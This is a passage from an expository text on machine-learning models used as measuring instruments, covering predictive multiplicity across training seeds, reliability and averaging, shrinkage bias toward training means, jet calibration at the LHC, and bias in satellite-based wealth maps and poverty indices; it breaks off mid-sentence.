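$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon\}.$$

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name *Rashomon* to machine learning in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case, which can happen on ordinary test cases as well as on new kinds of data. Nobody can list all the equally accurate versions of a neural network, so researchers usually sample them by training the same network many times.

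D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on versions with severe artificial damage.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
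| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on undamaged ones. Accuracy on undamaged images gave little or no indication of which copies would do best on the damaged ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

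However, pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Most of this loss was common to all 50 copies, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The effect of the seed also varied greatly with the type of damage, and was barely visible when brightness changed. D'Amour and colleagues add that changing the seed produces only a small part of the set of equally accurate models, since developers also make many other choices that leave test accuracy unchanged.

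Another of their experiments varied the inputs of a much simpler model. A polygenic score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so developers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. The researchers used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. All of the scores predicted about equally well for held-out British participants. Their performance differed far more for participants whom the researchers classed as "non-British", and the correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order. The selection made by a popular software tool was slightly better than the others for British participants but had no advantage in the other group.

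These scores are linear, so underspecification is not limited to neural networks. As with the two sensors, the likely explanation is that two variants that almost always occur together in one population can occur separately in another, and only one of them may affect the eye.

When a procedure is underspecified, removing a suspect cue may not reduce test performance. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a hospital model that predicts kidney injury, and found that the 15 resulting models relied to different extents on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered. Both partly reflect hospital routine. In a preliminary experiment, removing the time stamps from the inputs did not change test performance.

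### How far equally accurate models differ

Retraining with a new seed usually changes several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by training groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training cases, or only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They measured *ambiguity*, the share of test images on which at least one network in a set of similarly accurate networks gives a different answer from the rest. Ambiguity was up to about half for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, although each network was about 86% accurate. It was typically below 20% for Fashion-MNIST, which contains simpler pictures of clothing. Because one differing network is enough for an image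 to count, ambiguity overstates how often two typical networks disagree, and adding networks to the set can never lower it.

Models can also give the same answer while relying on different inputs. Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of networks that agreed on a case, using four *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Pairs with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important inputs than pairs that differed only in case order or dropout. The difference was clearer for tables of numbers than for images. Attribution scores are indirect evidence, and Apicella and colleagues do not treat them as proof that two networks work differently inside.

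In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models at once, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. Because the penalty pushes the models to differ, the experiment shows that such models exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

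The most relevant results for instruments that report numbers come from forecasting. Albini and colleagues compared 19 types of neural network on 11 public datasets. Networks with nearly equal error often produced very different forecasts, and some predicted changes in opposite directions. How much two networks' forecasts differed over their whole course was largely unrelated to how much they differed at individual times. Two roof boxes that are equally accurate hour by hour could therefore give opposite forecasts of whether the afternoon will be warmer than the morning.

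The seed that performs best on familiar data may also perform poorly on other data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), researchers adapted a speech recogniser several times from the same starting weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and the dropout. The spread in word error rate between seeds, as a percentage of the average error rate, was 1.1% on easy recordings similar to the training data, 4.7% on harder ones, and 18.6% on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. With so few seeds, that reversal could be chance, but the increase in spread is less likely to be.

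### Reliability across seeds

A developer who has trained several models can calculate how much of the variation in their readings is due to the seed. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, borrow a method for this from psychological testing. They treat the reading for case $i$ from a model with seed $s$ as

$$m_{i,s} = \theta_i + e_{i,s},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the average reading for that case over all possible seeds and $e_{i,s}$ is seed noise. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $\theta_i$ across cases and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The *reliability* of a single seed is the share of the variance across cases that would reappear after retraining:

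$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Averaging the readings of $K$ models divides the noise variance by $K$. The reliability of the average then follows the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

If one seed has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of $2/2.5$, or 0.8.

Reliability also depends on which cases the developer includes. Suppose the seed noise in the roof box has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Over a year in which temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 degrees, the reliability of one seed is above 0.99. Over a settled week in which they have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the reliability is 0.5, although the seed noise is the same.

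Li and Ni applied the method to two scores of how difficult a training image is for a network. EL2N is the size of the network's prediction error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates as training continues. Using eight seeds and all 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-100 dataset, they found a single-seed reliability of 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for dynamic uncertainty. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a developer would have to average EL2N over about four training runs to make it as reliable as dynamic uncertainty from a single run.

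Seed noise also weakens the correlation between a reading and anything else. The textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but the result can be very inaccurate when the reliabilities are low and poorly estimated. With two seeds and about 500 images per class, it gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of the 100 classes. Li and Ni instead apply the correction only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and they limit its size. Across all 50,000 images, their method raised the correlation between the two difficulty scores from 0.64 to 0.88.

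A network's internal values can be much less comparable across seeds than its outputs. Li and Ni trained three copies of a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, and compared the values that each computes just before its final answer. The reliability of the value at a given position was 0.003. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation that best matched one copy's values to another's. When they applied that rotation to the other half, the reliability was 0.813. The copies had learned much the same information but had stored it in different positions.

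### Averaging removes only seed noise

In Li and Ni's equation, $\theta_i$ is the average over seeds, which may be far from the true value. If $q_i$ is the true value and every seed has the same error $b$, the reading is $q_i + b + e_{i,s}$, and the mean squared error of an average over $K$ seeds is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Suppose the shared error is 1 degree and the seed noise is 0.5 degrees. One model has a root-mean-square error of 1.12 degrees, and the average of four models has an error of 1.03 degrees. As the engineer adds more models, the reliability approaches 1, but the error never falls below 1 degree. The shared error could come from the station thermometer's badly ventilated housing, or from a cue that every model uses. Models from different developers can also share errors, as language models often do.

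Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, also warn that models can agree on a wrong answer. They add that most developers have the resources to combine only a few models, and that two small groups of models from the same training procedure may still give different answers in borderline cases.

Averaging models can be worse than choosing one well. Suppose only $x_1$ still follows the temperature in winter. Averaging many runs with random starting values gives a $w$ of about 0.5, so the box shows 6 °C on the day when the air is at 2 °C. An engineer who knew to trust $x_1$ would set $w$ to 1 and get the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues make the same point about stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unfamiliar data. If some models do badly on such a test, the average of all of them may do worse than one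 chosen carefully.

### Correcting models where they disagree

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that two equally accurate models that disagree substantially can always be improved, because the cases where they differ show where at least one of them is wrong. The argument concerns predicted probabilities, such as a patient's risk of a disease. Nobody observes the true risk of a single patient, only whether the disease occurs, so the method compares averages over groups of cases.

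The procedure in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) first finds all cases where the predictions of models $f$ and $g$ differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. It splits these cases into those where $f$ is higher and those where $g$ is higher, and compares the average label in each group with each model's average prediction. It then picks the model and group with the greatest discrepancy, taking group size into account, and shifts that model's predictions for the group towards the labels. These steps repeat until few disagreements remain.

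The same arithmetic works for temperatures. Suppose $f$ reads well above $g$ on a tenth of days. On those days, $f$ averages 14 °C, $g$ averages 11 °C and the station thermometer averages 12 °C. Lowering $f$ by 2 degrees on those days reduces its squared error there by 4 on average, and its overall MSE by 0.4. A suitable correction always exists, because two averages that differ by more than $\epsilon$ cannot both be within $\epsilon/2$ of the average label. Each correction lowers a model's MSE by at least a fixed amount, and the MSE cannot go below zero, so the process eventually stops. The two models then differ by more than $\epsilon$ on less than a chosen share of cases. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) repeats this guarantee.

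In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) extended the method to larger groups of models. They start with the pairs that disagree most, use held-out labels to identify and correct the worse model in each pair, and apply the same correction to new cases where the pair disagrees in the same direction. This often reduced disagreement almost to zero while accuracy remained competitive. They acknowledge that the method cannot correct a bias that all the models share, since it relies on disagreement to find errors.

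To address this, they add a method that corrects each model separately, using the labels of similar cases. They also propose correcting "outliers", which are labels that differ sharply from the models' average prediction. Correcting outliers is reasonable if the labels contain occasional mistakes, but it is risky when the models are used as measuring instruments, because a correct label that differs from every model's prediction may be the only sign that the models share an error.

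Researchers can find disagreements by running two or more models on unlabelled observations from the place where people will use the instrument. To correct the models, they also need enough labels from the cases where the models disagree to estimate an average. If individual labels scatter by 2 degrees around the value the models should give, 64 independent labelled days would give the average to within about a quarter of a degree, which is enough to settle a disagreement of 3 degrees but not one of 0.2.

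The two-sensor models always agree in spring, so more spring labels cannot make them agree in winter. When their winter readings differ, the engineer can tell without labels that at least one model is wrong, as with the two learned thermometers that Žliobaitė describes. To find out which, the engineer would have to put the station thermometer back on the roof for part of the winter. Retraining on its readings would then move both models towards them, including any error caused by the thermometer's housing.

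## How the loss function and the mix of training cases change the scale

Winter labels would show the engineer which of two disagreeing boxes was wrong, but they would not guarantee a box that is right at every temperature. Even with exact labels, unlimited data and a very flexible formula, a trained box can read too warm on cold days and too cool on hot ones. The size of this error depends partly on how the developer scores mistakes and how often each temperature occurred in training. To isolate these two influences, suppose for now that the station thermometer is exact, so the label $y$ equals the temperature $q$.

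### Mean or median

Suppose the sensors give the same output on five occasions, when the air is at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 °C. The model receives the same input each time, so it has to give the same reading $r$. If the loss is the squared error, the total is $4(r-1)^2+(r-11)^2$, which is smallest when $r$ is 3, the mean of the five temperatures. If the loss is the absolute error, the total is $4|r-1|+|r-11|$. Raising $r$ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.1 to four of the errors and takes 0.1 off the fifth, so the total is smallest when $r$ is 1, the median.

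The reading of 3 has the lower mean squared error (16, against 20 for the reading of 1), but the reading of 1 has the lower mean absolute error (2, against 3.2). More data of the same kind would not make the two models agree. The choice of loss matters most for skewed quantities such as household wealth, because the mean and median of a symmetrical distribution are the same.

Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler (2022), in *Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics*, show what the squared error produces when the data are plentiful and the formula is flexible enough:

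$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\,q \mid x\,].$$

This is the *conditional mean*, the average value of the quantity among training cases with the observation $x$. Many traditional calibrations in particle physics aim for the most common value instead. Developers can also design a loss for a particular problem. *Deep Regression of Muon Energy with a K-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm* (Dorigo, Guglielmini and colleagues, 2022) measures the energy of muons, heavy relatives of electrons, from the radiation they give off in a detector. Some muons leave very unusual signals, so the physicists chose a loss that levels off for large errors.

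### One sensor, two scales

Bayes' rule shows how the training sample affects the conditional mean:

$$m(x) = \int q\;\frac{p(x \mid q)\;p_{\text{train}}(q)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\;dq.$$

The term $p(x \mid q)$ describes how the sensors respond to a given temperature. The term $p_{\text{train}}(q)$ describes how often that temperature occurred in training. *Stable response* is the assumption that a given value of the quantity produces the same distribution of observations in a new setting as it did in training:

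$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid q) = p_{\text{train}}(x \mid q).$$

The assumption fails if the sensors also respond to something that has changed, such as dirt in the air. But even when it holds exactly, the reading can be wrong, because the formula still contains $p_{\text{train}}(q)$.

Suppose the air is either 10 or 20 °C, and a certain sensor output occurs on half of the 10-degree days and a quarter of the 20-degree days. If the two temperatures are equally common in training, two thirds of the training days with that output are 10-degree days, and the model reads 13.3 °C. If 20-degree days are four times as common, only one third of the training days with that output are 10-degree days, and the model reads 16.7 °C for the same output.

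The case that Gambhir and colleagues work through in detail has bell-shaped distributions. Let the temperatures in training have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and let the sensor output be the true temperature plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The conditional mean is then

$$m(x) = \mu + k\,(x-\mu), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_x^2}.$$

When the temperature is $q$, the sensor output averages $q$, so the reading averages $\mu + k(q-\mu)$ and its average error is

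$$\mathbb{E}[\,m(x)-q \mid q\,] = (k-1)(q-\mu).$$

Since $k$ is less than 1, readings are on average too low above the training mean and too high below it. This is *shrinkage*, the pull of readings towards the average of the training sample. (An approximate formula for the same error earlier in the physicists' paper has the wrong sign.)

If the training temperatures had a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, $k$ is 100/125, or 0.8. On days that are truly 20 degrees above the training mean, the box reads 16 degrees above it on average. Using the same sensor with a training standard deviation of only 5 degrees changes the scale. $k$ is then 0.5, and the box reads an average of 10 degrees above the mean on such days.

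Moving the box to another town also shifts its readings. Suppose the training mean was 15 °C and $k$ is 0.8. On days at 5 °C the box reads 7 °C on average, so in a town where 5 °C is usual, its readings would be about 2 degrees too high all year.

More training days do not bring $k$ closer to 1. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives this for models whose inputs contain measurement noise. The shrinkage depends on the ratio of the noise to the spread of true values, not on the sample size. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) adds that the shrinkage is not caused by having too few extreme examples or by noisy labels, because errors in the labels average out. A model trained on very few extreme cases may shrink its predictions even more, and extra data can remove that additional shrinkage.

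A wider range of temperatures helps. If the engineer trained the box in a climate chamber, with temperatures spread by 50 degrees, $k$ would be 0.99. Less sensor noise would also help.

### Why accuracy favours the shrunken reading

The engineer could display the sensor output $x$, which is correct on average at every temperature, but a different display would score better in a test on held-out days.

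| | Training spread of 10 | Training spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope $k$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average reading when the truth is 20 above the mean | +16 | +10 |
| MSE of the shrunken reading | 20 | 12.5 |
| MSE of the unshrunken reading | 25 | 25 |

In the first column, the unshrunken reading's only error is sensor noise, so its MSE is $5^2$, or 25. Multiplying by 0.8 reduces the noise part to 16 but adds a bias of a fifth of each day's distance from the mean. The average square of that bias is 4. The total is 20, so a developer who selects by test error will pick the instrument with the biased scale.

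The shrunken reading's advantage comes from days near the mean. On a day $d$ degrees from the mean, its expected squared error is $16 + 0.04d^2$, which exceeds the unshrunken reading's 25 once $d$ is more than 15. About 87% of days are within 15 degrees of the mean. On the other 13%, which include the heatwaves and hard frosts, the unshrunken reading is more accurate.

*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) proves a general form of this result. For ordinary least squares, the slope of the readings against the true values equals $R^2$. Soyeurt's formula for the share of C16:0 in milk fat had an $R^2$ of 0.50, so a cow whose true share was 2 grams above average would get a reading only about 1 gram above average.

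Lee and Chen also propose a version of least squares that forces the slope to be 1. In their simulations, this raised the MSE from 0.25 to 0.30 when the inputs were informative and $R^2$ was about 0.84. When $R^2$ was about 0.34, it tripled the MSE, from about 1 to 3, because correcting the scale of an instrument that extracts little information greatly amplifies its noise.

The same conflict arose in the muon study. Its method estimates a muon's energy by averaging the true energies of training muons with similar signals. For a muon at the top of the training range, these neighbours all have the same energy or less, so the average is too low, and at the bottom it is too high. Correcting the estimates afterwards spoiled overall performance. Dorigo and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that penalises departures from a straight-line scale, and acknowledged that the result would generally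 not have the lowest squared error.

### Calibrating jets

Particle colliders such as the Large Hadron Collider produce *jets*, which are narrow sprays of particles. Physicists calibrate their detectors with simulated events, where they know the true energy of every jet. They then look for undiscovered particles, so they need a calibration that also works on events unlike the ones they trained it on.

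Gambhir and colleagues tested this with a simulation of CMS, one of the collider's main detectors. They wanted to infer the combined mass of the two leading jets in an event from the mass reconstructed from the detector's signals. The first sample contained ordinary jets, which become much rarer as the mass rises. For the second sample, they gave the same events new weights, so that nearly all the weight lay close to 2.8 TeV (trillion electronvolts), to imitate the decay of a heavy new particle. Because the underlying events were the same, the detector's response to a given true mass was, by design, the same in both samples.

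Before calibration, the reconstructed mass was about 5% too low in both the ordinary sample and the sample that imitated a new particle. After a neural network was trained with squared error on half of the ordinary events, the average ratio of its reading to the true mass was close to 1 on the other half but far from 1 on the new-particle sample. The response had not changed, so the error came from the different mix of true masses in that sample. Testing on the held-out half of the ordinary sample could not detect it.

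One remedy, *numerical inversion*, works like the forward and backward calibration of a caliper. The physicist first fits the average observation for each true value,

$$g(q) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid q\,],$$

and then uses this function in reverse, so that the reading is $g^{-1}(x)$. If the detector shows 95% of the true mass on average, the physicist divides by 0.95. How often each mass occurred in training no longer matters, because $g$ is an average over events with the same true mass.

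Numerical inversion can still leave some bias if $g$ is curved. Suppose the observation averages $q^2$ and is equally likely to be 5 or 13 when the true value is 3. The inverted readings are 2.24 and 3.61, which average 2.92 rather than 3. The method is also difficult to use when the observation consists of many numbers. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, has extended it with neural networks, but Gambhir and colleagues describe the results as typically biased.

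They favour *maximum-likelihood calibration*, which reports the true value that would make the observation most probable:

$$m(x) = \underset{q}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(x \mid q).$$

To find it, they train a network to score pairs of observations and true values, giving high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs matched at random. The ideal score, apart from a constant, is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{train}}(x,q)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(q)} = \log \frac{p(x \mid q)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

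The frequency of $q$ cancels out. For a given observation, the remaining denominator is the same for every $q$, so the value with the highest score is also the most likely. A network trained this way on ordinary jets gave readings that were correct on average in both samples.

Maximum likelihood does not remove bias in every problem. If the observation $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $q$, the maximum likelihood estimate of $q$ is $x$ itself, which is on average only half of $q$. The training sample must also cover the range of values that the instrument will measure, and the simulated detector must respond like the real one. Physicists adjust simulations to match real events, but in 2022 Gambhir and colleagues knew of no way to do this that didn't depend on the mix of events.

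### From wealth maps to the effects of policies

Shrinkage can also distort estimates of a policy's effects. Surveyors visit only some of Africa's villages and seldom return to the same ones, so researchers train models to predict the wealth of surveyed villages from satellite images. They then use the models' predictions for villages and years without a survey. Wealth is usually measured by an index of household possessions, and whether that index captures poverty is a separate question.

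Suppose a village with true index value $q$ gets a reading of $a + kq$ on average, and a programme raises the index by $\tau$ in randomly chosen villages. Subtracting the average reading in the other villages from the average in the treated villages cancels the constant $a$ but not the slope $k$, so the estimated effect is only $k\tau$ on average.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) measured this slope with survey data from about 69,000 village or neighbourhood clusters in Africa and a wealth index that runs from 0 to 100. The models had an $R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.76 on held-out clusters, which is good for this task, and an average slope of 0.79. With that slope, a programme that raises the index by 5 points appears to raise it by about 4.

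Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, surveyed papers in general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 that used satellite or similar data in place of a measured outcome. Half of the papers trained a predictor and then compared its average predictions for treated and untreated groups. They prove that, for a yes-or-no outcome, this method pulls the estimated effect towards zero whenever the predictor is imperfect. If the data contained no information about the outcome, every prediction would be the same, and the researcher would report a very precise estimate of zero.

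They propose a correction that assumes stable response. (They call this assumption "measurement stability", which Žliobaitė uses to mean agreement among accepted models.) Suppose that in a labelled sample, the average reading is 0.7 for burned fields and 0.3 for unburned ones. In a separate experiment, some farmers receive payments not to burn, and their fields average 0.42, against 0.50 for the others. A change from all fields burned to none would lower the average reading by 0.4, so the corrected estimate is that the payments reduced burning by 0.08/0.4, or 20 percentage points, rather than the 8 points suggested by the difference in averages.

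In a real crop-burning experiment in India, the corrected estimate implied that the usual method understated the effect by 47%. That figure depends on the correction's assumptions, since nobody had measured burning in the experiment itself. One assumption is that the payments changed the images only by changing whether farmers burned. Researchers can partly check this by repeating the calculation with a different summary of the images, which should give the same effect if the assumptions hold. In an application to household poverty, where surveys had measured the outcome, the corrected estimates were close to the survey result.

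### Correcting the slope

Pettersson and colleagues want one wealth map to serve many studies, an approach they call "one map, many trials". Their simplest method is a linear correction. The makers of the map fit a straight line to the readings as a function of the survey values in held-out villages, and reverse it:

$$\text{corrected reading} = \frac{\text{reading}-\hat a}{\hat k}.$$

Dividing by a slope of 0.79 corrects an apparent effect of 3.95 points to 5. The makers need no labels from the later studies, because a fixed model's average reading at a given level of wealth depends only on how the images vary with wealth. If that relationship is stable, the slope stays the same when the villages are richer or poorer than those in training.

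The simulations tested the methods on 51 true effects between −2 and 2, using models with an average $R^2$ of about 0.5. Estimates from an unbiased method would have a slope of 1 when plotted against the true effects.

| Method | Slope against true effects | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected readings | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Penalty for bias during training | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Linear correction | 1.01 | 0.05 |
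| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The last method shifts each reading by an amount that depends on how quickly nearby readings become rarer. In the survey data, it raised the slope for the average wealth of local regions from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. The published formula does not explain this improvement. It adds the term $\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dr}\log p(r)$ to each reading $r$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $p(r)$ describes how common a reading is, and then divides by $k$, which the researchers set to 1 in their experiments. Among high readings, larger ones are rarer, so the added term is negative and lowers them further. Undoing shrinkage requires subtracting the term, which the researchers' software presumably did.

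The penalty in the table comes from Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact of Electricity Access*. They divided villages into fifths by wealth and penalised the model for its average error in the worst fifth. Using this model to study the spread of the electricity grid in Uganda, they estimated that access raised the wealth index by 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.37. The same model trained with plain squared error predicted wealth better but gave an estimate of 0.13, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24. The squared-error estimate is smaller, as expected from shrinkage, but the intervals overlap and the true effect is unknown, so we cannot conclude that 0.22 is the better estimate. With African survey data, Pettersson and colleagues found that the penalty brought the slope to 0.99 but lowered $R^2$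 to between 0.67 and 0.70.

The linear correction assumes that readings change linearly with wealth, that the slope is the same in the new study, and that the remaining errors are unrelated to the treatment. Pettersson and colleagues warn that it corrects only for shrinkage and that users should not treat the corrected readings as fully unbiased.

Their comparison of aid projects shows why the last assumption matters. For 29 combinations of funder and project type, they compared villages in regions that had received aid with villages elsewhere, using both survey values and readings. A slope of 0.79 should have made the differences in the readings about a fifth too small, but many nearly matched the survey differences without any correction. Villages in regions with Chinese-funded education projects were 13.02 points wealthier in the surveys and 13.01 points wealthier in the readings. Dividing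 by 0.79 would have raised the second figure to 16.5.

The likely reason is that these regions already looked different from space, for example because they had more towns. A conditional mean is correct on average for any group of villages selected by what their images show. But in a randomised programme, treated villages are slightly richer than untreated ones whose images look the same, and the readings don't include that difference because the images show only part of the wealth the programme added.

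### Errors that depend on the treatment

If $e$ is the error of a reading and $A$ is the treatment, the error in the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e, A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)},$$

apart from the usual problem that treated places may differ in other ways. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, use this expression to study how roads affect forests. When the treatment is simply present or absent, it equals the difference in average error between the two groups. If a model underestimates forest cover by 2 points near roads and overestimates it by 3 points elsewhere, roads that have no effect will appear to reduce forest cover by 5 points. Shrinkage alone gives $(k-1)\tau$, which is zero when the true effect is zero, but errors like these can create an effect or reverse its sign.

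Sanford and colleagues demonstrated this with labelled satellite data from West Africa. They assigned forest cover at random, so that roads had no effect on it. They then made roads less likely on slopes and made the images of slopes greener without changing the true forest cover, to mimic satellites' tendency to overestimate forest on steep ground. A standard model's predictions showed a statistically significant negative effect of roads on forest cover.

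A researcher with some labelled cases can check for bias by regressing the model's errors on the treatment. This works if the labelled cases are representative of the rest, but it can require many of them. In the simulation, an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.025 required more than 2,500 labelled cases.

The proposed remedy is to train a second model, called an adversary, to predict the treatment from the first model's errors. Training penalizes the first model when the adversary succeeds. This removed the false effect in the simulation, and on real data it recovered the relation between roads and forest cover found in the labels. However, the training is unstable, and a single run sometimes gives a worse estimate than a standard model. The correction also applies to only one treatment, so a map corrected for errors related to roads may still have errors related to irrigation or electricity.

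Sometimes the model responds to the treatment directly. Ratledge and colleagues give the example of a model that uses roads to predict whether a village is poor. If a government builds a road there, the model's estimate of wealth rises even if nobody becomes richer. For their study of electricity, they therefore left night-time lights out of the images and removed household electricity from the wealth index. They argue that power lines are hardly visible in the daytime images, whose pixels are 30 metres wide.

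### When shrinkage is right

Lee and Chen distinguish two ways of averaging the error in a least-squares reading. The error averages to zero across cases with the same observation if the model fits, but it does not across cases with the same true value unless the prediction is perfect. Which average matters depends on what the user wants to know.

If the sensor reads 20 degrees above the mean on a day from the population with a spread of 10, the best guess for the temperature under squared error is 16 degrees above the mean. Such high readings come more often from ordinary days with a large upward error than from truly extreme days with a downward one. For the same reason, an aid agency choosing villages from satellite images can use readings shrunk toward the mean, if the villages come from the population in the training sample.

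Shrinking each reading biases the average of repeated measurements of one object. If the engineer puts 100 boxes with independent noise in a room that is 20 degrees above the training mean, the shrunken readings will average near 16 degrees above it, while the unshrunken outputs will average close to 20. Someone who still wanted to shrink the combined result should average the unshrunken outputs first and then shrink only slightly, because the average has much less noise than a single output.

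Both shrunken and unshrunken readings miscount the cases beyond a threshold. With a spread of 10 degrees and noise of 5, 6.7% of days are truly more than 15 degrees below the mean. The shrunken readings put 4.7% of days there because they vary too little, and the unshrunken readings put 9.0% there because noise makes them vary too much. A government that counts poor villages from a wealth map faces the same error, even if its best guess for each village is as good as the images allow.

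The maker of an instrument usually cannot know which of these uses people will have for it. Publishing the unshrunken reading together with the size of its noise would leave the choice to them. A user with a known population, of mean $\mu'$ and spread $\sigma'$, can then calculate the best guess for a single case as

$$\mu' + \frac{\sigma'^2}{\sigma'^2+\sigma_x^2}\,(x-\mu'),$$

with the population they are studying in place of the one that happened to be in the training data.

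## When the training label is not the quantity

Correcting the slope of a wealth map brings its readings into line with the survey index that its makers used as the label, but gives no evidence that the index captures poverty. The roof engineer could in principle find out whether the station thermometer reads high by comparing it with a better one, because physicists agree on what air temperature is. But economists have several competing definitions of poverty, and a household can be poor under one and not another.

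The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug argued in 2022 that developers avoid this problem by changing the task. For example, an aid agency wants to know how poor the people in a region are. The developers train a model to reproduce an existing poverty index from satellite images or phone records, and report how closely its predictions match the index. The model therefore predicts what a particular survey would have recorded, although the goal was to measure poverty. Mussgnug calls this *predictive reframing*. Developers then no longer have to ask whether the index suits the region or the decision that depends on it, yet they still present their model as a way to find the poor.

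### Eight answers from a phone survey

Mussgnug's main example comes from Rwanda. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015) combined anonymised call and text records from the country's largest mobile network with a phone survey of a random sample of 856 subscribers. A program turned each person's records into several thousand numbers that described, for example, when they called, how far they travelled and how many contacts they had. A regression that drops unhelpful inputs then selected the numbers that predicted wealth.

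The label for wealth came from eight answers. Respondents reported whether they owned a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle or motor scooter, whether they had electricity, how large the household was and how many children it had. The researchers combined these answers into their *first principal component*. If $z_j$ is the answer to question $j$, put on a common scale, the index is

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j z_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{8} w_j^2 = 1,$$

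with the weights $w_j$ that make $y$ vary as much as possible between respondents. Answers that rise and fall together get large weights. Homes with electricity are more likely to have a television and a refrigerator, so it is reasonable to think that this shared variation has something to do with wealth. But the calculation uses only the answers' correlations with each other, and no information about who is poor. The researchers had chosen the eight questions partly because they tracked a similar component from a longer government survey, and partly because people could answer them quickly over the phone.

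The readings had a cross-validated correlation of 0.68 with the index. Blumenstock and colleagues then applied the model to the other 1.5 million subscribers and averaged the readings by district. Across Rwanda's 30 districts, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with a wealth index from a government survey of 12,792 households. Their phone survey cost $12,000 and took four weeks, while a national household survey typically costs more than $1 million and takes at least a year.

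The district result is good evidence that the model agrees with a wealth index, since the government interviewed different people in a different way. Part of the agreement comes from the large gap between town and countryside, though some agreement remains within each. But the two indices being compared are of the same general kind, so they could agree closely and still omit the same things. For example, a family whose main earner has just lost a job may be eating less, but it still owns its refrigerator, so neither index would reflect the change.

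### Why two good links may not make a chain

A developer could reply that this is only a division of labour. One group checks that the model matches the index, and another group, which knows more about poverty, checks that the index measures poverty. If both checks succeed, the model should be a good measure of poverty.

Mussgnug's first answer is that, in practice, developers seldom make clear that the second check has not been done yet, and officials and journalists may not realise it. The other answer applies even if everyone communicates perfectly. Even if the model tracks the index and the index tracks poverty, the model may not track poverty, because neither group examines how the mismatches between model and index relate to poverty.

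Correlations show how much this can matter. Rescale the reading $m$, the index $y$ and the household's true wealth $q$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that $m$ and $y$ have a correlation of 0.8, and that $y$ and $q$ do too. Then

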